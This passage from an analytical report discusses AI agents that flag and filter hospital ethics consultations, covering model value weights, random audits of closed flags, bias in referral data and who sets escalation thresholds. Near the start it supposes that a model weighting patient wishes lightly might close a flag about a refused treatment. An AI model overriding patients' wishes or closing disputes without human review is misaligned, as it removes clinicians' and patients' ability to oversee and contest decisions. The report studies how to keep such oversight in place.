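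Chandak and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, helping the patient, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A model with those weights might close a flag about a treatment the patient refused because it rates the treatment as beneficial.

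The exact weights are uncertain, because only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values when other physicians relabelled the values at stake in each case. The models furthest from the physicians stayed mostly the same, so the comparison of which models differ most from physicians is more reliable. The cases also did not allow fact-gathering, consultation or negotiation, which make up most of an ethics service's work.

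### How far an AI may close a flag

Research on patients' online messages suggests that hospitals should sort flags cautiously. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) concludes that none of the models it tested was fit to sort messages unsupervised. It recommends that people review urgent cases even when models agree, and that ambiguous cases go to a person instead of being "silently resolved". Automatic acceptance might suit messages that several models rate as low-risk, if the hospital audits them.

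An AI could reasonably merge duplicate ethics flags by itself, because the original flag stays open. If it sends a flag to another service, it could close the flag once that service accepts the problem. If finding a missing fact settles a flag, it could close the flag once the clinician confirms this. It should not close a flag by deciding who is right.

Jeffrey Byrnes and Michael Robinson give two reasons for that limit in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*. The first is that staff need to explain ethical decisions to families and colleagues, and an AI's recommendation does not equip them to do so. They describe a 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth and began refusing his medication in hospital. The nurses wanted neither to let him stop nor to force the drugs on him. An ethicist agreed that forcing a single life-saving dose can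 sometimes be right, but pointed out that this patient would have to be forced twice a day, indefinitely, and that the treatment could not work in the long run without his cooperation. With this reasoning, the team could explain its decision.

Software might have reached the same conclusion and reported that autonomy outweighed the benefit to his health. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points. They apply the objection even to fairly transparent designs such as METHAD, an earlier system that Dutta Roy (2025), in *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, describes as modelling ethical principles in a network called a fuzzy cognitive map. Staff could see how much weight each principle received, but not why.

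This objection is weaker against current language models, which can write an argument like the ethicist's. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the models' explanations usually discussed values on both sides before recommending one option. The written reasons may not be what produced the recommendation, but a nurse can still judge whether the point about twice-daily force is a good one, unless the AI has closed the flag and nobody reads the explanation.

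The second objection is a dilemma about authority. If clinicians may ignore the AI's advice, they will follow it only when they already agree, so it adds nothing. If they must follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation. The first half seems too strong, because human ethicists' advice isn't usually binding either, yet people still change their minds when they hear a good reason. The second half applies to automatic closing, because closing a flag is in effect a binding decision that the dispute doesn't need an ethicist, and the people who might object may never learn that the agent raised the flag.

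The case for giving AI a larger role is strongest in hospitals with no working ethics service. Stroud and Sharp suggest that future systems could support the moral reasoning of staff there who have no ethics training. Byrnes and Robinson accept that the idea will appeal to rural and underfunded hospitals. Many ethics services in the smallest hospitals see almost no cases, so a nurse there may have nobody experienced to ask, and an imperfect AI adviser could be better than none.

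That argument supports letting an AI advise the staff, who would still make the decision. The AI could help the nurse put the problem into words, find the hospital's policy and list questions for the family. The argument doesn't support letting the AI close flags, because a hospital with almost no ethics cases has no overload to relieve and may already be missing disputes. For exempt cases, a small hospital would need someone to call, perhaps an ethicist at a larger hospital who can join the family meeting by video.

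## Checking what the filter leaves out

Ethicists may not already see most of the patients who need them. If people now ask for far too few consultations, some of a surge in flags would reflect real need, and a hospital that cut the surge to three cases a week would hide that need again. Filtering flags to protect ethicists makes sense if they already see most of these patients.

### How much need goes unmet

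Danis, Grady and colleagues surveyed 671 patients and relatives at five hospitals in the Washington and Baltimore area for *Ethical Concerns of Patients and Family Members Arising During Illness* (2023). Seventy percent had faced at least one ethical concern during their own or a relative's illness, such as whether to limit life-sustaining treatment or whether someone in the family could still make decisions. More than three-quarters were at least somewhat interested in help from an ethics consultant in future.

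*Communication of patients' and family members' ethical concerns to their healthcare providers* (Noorulhuda, Grady and colleagues, 2023) reports what people in the same survey had done about these concerns. Of the 468 who had one, 299 had discussed it with clinical staff. That is 64%, or 74% if the 64 people who didn't answer the question are excluded. Forty had told nobody, not even a relative. About 40% of those who gave an opinion agreed that they hadn't known whom to talk to, and about a quarter had felt powerless to speak up.

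These figures don't show how common unmet need is. Only 37% of the people invited took part, and the survey left out patients who didn't speak English or seemed distressed. Participants could also describe a concern from an earlier illness, so the 70% is not a rate per hospital stay. Many of the concerns didn't need an ethicist. The most common was how to plan ahead or complete an advance directive, which a nurse or social worker can often help with. Danis and Grady's team suggests that hospitals deal with common concerns systematically as well as case by case. For example, a routine conversation about advance directives at admission could settle many of these concerns before an agent flagged them.

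Some people who want an ethicist can't get one. Every hospital in the national survey allows patients to ask. But in Relias Media's *Survey: Patient and Family Ethical Worries May Go Undetected*, the bioethicist Ana Iltis says she knows of several patients who tried and were told that only an attending physician could make the request. This is anecdotal, and she notes that the hospitals' actual policy may have been different. Other families never ask, and Ann Heesters, an ethics director in Toronto, says in NewsNation's *Study finds potential disparities in pediatric ethics consultations* that they "may not even know we exist".

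Staff face similar obstacles. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* asked nurses and doctors in San Diego who had never requested a consultation why they hadn't. Among the nurses, 31% didn't know how to contact the service, and 17% thought the attending physician would disagree with the request, compared with 3% of the doctors. One nurse wrote that ethics is "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons". Only about one nurse in 18 answered the survey, but an agent could plausibly help, since the risk of annoying a surgeon would not deter it.

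Low use of ethics consultation does not by itself prove unmet need. Relias Media's *Too Few Ethics Consults for Children With Chronic Critical Illness* describes a study of 385 children at six academic centres, all with ethics committees. Fewer than 1% of the children had an ethics consultation, which seems very low given that their families often face decisions about life support. But the study doesn't show how many families were in a dispute that their own doctors couldn't resolve. In *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, staff rated the usefulness of ethics consultation at nearly 9 out of 10 but their own need for it at just over 5.

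### What follows for a hospital with too few ethicists

An unanswered flag doesn't help the patient. If the example hospital escalated every real case its agents found, most of those patients would join a queue that never cleared, along with the patients whose nurses had phoned.

The hospital could also hire more ethicists, and it might not need many. In the earlier calculation, accurate agents left the service 258 cases a year behind. Based on the caseloads that individual hospitals have reported, handling those cases would take about 1.3 to 2 more full-time posts. Screening the flags would take additional staff time. This is a real cost, but a 500-bed hospital could afford it if it thought the consultations were worthwhile.

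A filter can make that decision less likely. If the hospital raises its threshold until the flags fit the staff it has, the queue stays short and people asking for another post can't point to a shortage. The hospital can avoid this by logging every case that the agents held back only because the ethicists were busy. In the earlier example, the threshold rose from a 6% chance of needing an ethicist with an empty queue to 25% with 17 cases open. With more staff, the hospital would have looked at the cases in between. A year's count of these cases, with a sample reviewed to find out how many needed an ethicist, would be much better evidence for a budget meeting than a general complaint about workload.

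### Why misses are hard to see

When the filter wrongly closes a flag, usually nobody finds out because no expert looks at the case, whereas an ethicist who receives a needless flag recognizes it within minutes.

With one check per admission and a sorter like Stanford's, the example hospital could confidently report that 57% of the flags reaching its ethicists were correct. But each year the agents would fail to flag 50 patients who needed an ethicist, the sorter would discard the flags for another 27 who needed one, and none of these patients would appear in any report.

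A few misses come to light. If a nurse phones the ethics service about a patient whose flag the filter closed, the filter probably missed a case. The hospital should check every request from a person against the closed flags to find such misses with little effort. Complaints and lawsuits reveal others. But these misses involve patients with somebody to speak up for them. The ethics service is much less likely to get a call about a patient with no family and no advance directive.

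### Reviewing closed flags at random

Ethicists can remedy this by reviewing a random sample of closed flags. Suppose the hospital's daily checks produce 6,675 flags a year and its filter closes 5,000 of them. An ethicist reviews 200 of the closed flags, chosen at random, and finds that none needed a consultation.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't mean the filter missed nobody. If the true share of misses is p, the chance that a sample of 200 contains none is

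(1 − p)^200.

That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one sample in twenty would be clean, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1.5%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this upper limit at 95% confidence by dividing 3 by the size of the clean sample.

Across 5,000 closed flags, 1.5% is 75 missed cases, more than a third of the consultations the service can do in a year.

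| Closed flags reviewed, none needing an ethicist | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed cases this still allows among 5,000 | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 150 | 25 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 75 | 50 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 30 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 | 250 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. If the review does find misses, the range is still wide. For example, four misses in a sample of 200 would suggest about 100 missed cases in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 250.

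Four reviews a week come to about 200 a year and take an hour of staff time a week. Weekly reviews are better than doing them all in December, because a patient whose flag closed yesterday may still be in the hospital and can get help. The reviewer shouldn't know what the filter decided, since seeing the program's answer may have swayed the hospitalists at Stanford. A hospital can hide the decision by mixing closed flags with escalated ones and removing the labels.

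The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every miss, which is optimistic if they only read the chart. Kogetsu and Koimizu's ethicists learned of some conflicts only by talking to ward staff. If reviewers catch two-thirds of the misses, a clean sample of 200 allows about 112 missed cases instead of 75. Phoning the ward about some sampled patients would help, though those reviews would take longer.

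Reviewing closed flags also can't find patients whom the agents never flagged. With one check per admission, the 50 unflagged patients who need an ethicist are spread among more than 23,000 others. A random sample of 200 would contain none of them about two times in three. To find them, the hospital would do better to look where disputes are likely, for example by sending someone to the intensive care unit each week to ask the nurses what worries them.

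### Whether ethicists would agree

A reviewer's verdict depends on their standard for which cases need a consultation, and ethicists may have different standards. No published study appears to have measured how often ethicists agree when given the same cases.

The indirect evidence suggests a fair amount of disagreement. *The Wide Variability in Ethics Consult Mandates* reports on 36 leading American teaching hospitals, only 18 of which had a policy requiring an ethics consultation in certain situations. The most common triggers in these policies were families' requests for possibly inappropriate treatment and decisions for patients with nobody to represent them. Services also classify their cases differently. Relias Media's *Study Sheds Light on How Clinical Ethics Consults Are Categorized* describes an analysis that found 27 classification systems, only seven of which included all of the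 five most common categories. In the same article, the researcher Chuang says it is still an open question which cases should routinely go to ethics.

Hospitals with different policies may still employ ethicists who would agree about a particular patient, so a hospital should measure agreement for itself. Two ethicists could separately review the same 200 closed flags. Suppose each decides that four needed a consultation, but only two flags are on both lists. They agree on 196 of the 200 flags, or 98%, but they would agree on about 96% by chance because each decided that nearly all the flags needed no consultation. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49. The flags they disagree on are worth discussing because they show where the written criteria, which the agents also use, are unclear.

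### Who gets a consultation now

A hospital might train its filter on past requests, since it has years of them. The filter would then learn which patients staff used to refer, but the referred patients were not a fair sample of those who needed help.

In *Ethics committee consultation due to conflict over life-sustaining treatment*, Courtwright, Romain and colleagues compared 169 consultations at a large academic hospital with its 243,197 adult admissions from 2007 to 2013. The odds of a consultation over life-sustaining treatment were 2.5 times as high for nonwhite patients as for white patients, and 1.8 times as high for low-income patients. Being underinsured made no clear difference.

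Relias Media's *Patients’ Race, Insurance Status Affect Likelihood of Ethics Consult* describes a study by Olszewski and colleagues that compared 209 children who had an ethics consultation with 836 similar patients who did not. Children with public insurance or none were more likely to have a consultation, as were Black and Hispanic children and those whose families used Spanish in the hospital.

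Neither study explains the difference. Olszewski suggests that some groups may face more ethical dilemmas because they arrive sicker after years of worse care. Staff may also call the ethics service sooner when a family is unlike them. She imagines a team that gives a white family more time to accept testing for brain death but calls an ethicist immediately for a minority family. She adds that more consultations aren't necessarily harmful, because a good ethicist who hears the family's account as well as the team's may notice bias the team has missed.

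The timing of consultations also differs between patient groups. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* found that English speakers at the University of California, Irvine, had their consultation a median of 7 days after admission, compared with 20 days for Spanish speakers. Only 30 patients spoke Spanish, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. *Study: Ethics Consults Happen Earlier if Patient Is Female* reports that requests for African-American men came significantly later in their stay than those for other groups.

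A filter trained on these records could make two mistakes. If 200 of 10,000 white patients and 200 of 10,000 nonwhite patients needed an ethicist, but staff requested consultations for 60 of the white patients and 150 of the nonwhite ones, the filter would learn that the same dispute is 2.5 times as likely to need an ethicist when the patient is nonwhite. It would miss more white patients and flag disagreements with nonwhite families sooner. The second mistake would affect Spanish speakers. A filter trained to predict whether a request is imminent would learn that they rarely have one on day 7, so it would flag their cases later.

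Removing race and language from the data wouldn't fix this, because a chart contains other clues, such as an interpreter's note or the type of insurance. A language model that follows written criteria doesn't need past requests as training data, so it avoids part of the problem. But it still relies on what staff chose to write down. If nurses describe one father as "concerned" and another as "hostile", the model may flag only the second.

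Random review provides fairer labels, because an ethicist judges patients whether or not anyone asked for help. A hospital should then compare miss rates between groups, which takes a larger sample. If a tenth of the closed flags concern Spanish speakers, a sample of 200 will include about 20 of those flags. Finding no misses among those 20 is consistent with a true miss rate of almost 14%. To get the 1.5% limit for Spanish speakers, the hospital would have to review 200 of their flags.

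### Who sets the threshold and who answers for it

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on what clinicians want. It surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs about AI agents that would issue prescriptions without a doctor's approval, but would pass a case to a clinician when the agent's confidence fell below a threshold. Two-thirds said they would not permit agents to prescribe in this way without such escalation.

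Respondents disagreed about who should set the threshold, and no single answer won a majority. Just under 60% chose some form of oversight body, such as a regulator, an independent clinical board or a group that included patients. Only 5.3% chose the AI company.

LaRocco and colleagues also described four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug an agent had prescribed, and asked the clinicians who was responsible. In all four, the clinicians on average held organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the hospital) more responsible than individuals. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed with the prescription, so they held individuals relatively more responsible when a clinician had been shown the problem.

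Most respondents came from one university health system, and clinicians may naturally say that others should take the blame. The survey was also about drugs, where a serious reaction is usually obvious. Nobody has asked ethicists or patients these questions about ethics flags.

It is reasonable to tie people's responsibility for a case to whether they had a chance to review it, and this applies well to a filter. If the filter closes a flag and the patient then receives treatment he had refused, the ward doctor can't fairly be held responsible for a flag she never saw. The hospital should be held responsible because it chose the threshold. If an ethicist read the flag and declined the case, she shares the responsibility, though less so if the hospital gave her only five minutes to decide.

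The ethics service shouldn't set the threshold alone, because a high threshold reduces its own workload. Hospital managers also have an interest in a high threshold, since it helps them avoid the cost of another post. A small group that also includes a nurse, a doctor and a patient representative would be harder for either side to control. The group should publish the threshold and its reasons within the hospital, and one named executive should be accountable for the results.

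### What to measure before and after

A hospital needs baseline data from before it deployed its agents to tell what they have changed. Much of that data comes from ordinary record-keeping. At Strong Memorial Hospital in New York State, ethicists log who asked for each consultation, the main ethical issue, the patient's clinical service and the time spent, according to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education*.

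| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Requests from people each week, by role | A fall may mean that staff assume the agent has already called. |
| Time from request or flag to first contact, and the number of open cases | Rising waits are the most direct sign of overload. |
| Ethicists' hours on screening, consultation and teaching | Teaching may disappear before waits get longer. |
| Patients helped for every 100 flags | Counting patients prevents repeated flags from inflating the result. |
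| Misses found by random review, including any from the exempt categories | Closed flags have no other regular check. |
| Days from admission to consultation, by race, language and insurance | Agents could narrow the present gaps or widen them. |

The baseline should cover at least a year. The example hospital receives about 40 requests in three months, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by 12. A single quarter could therefore hide a real change or suggest one that didn't happen.

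The measures that depend on flags need a trial run. For a month or two, the agents could send flags only to a reviewer, who would count them, judge a sample and step in if a patient was in urgent need. This would show the hospital roughly how many flags to expect before it let any reach the ethics service. The hospital should also decide beforehand what would make it switch escalation off, such as eight open cases or a wait of more than two days for a nurse who has called about a patient. Staff will find that harder to agree on once a queue has formed.
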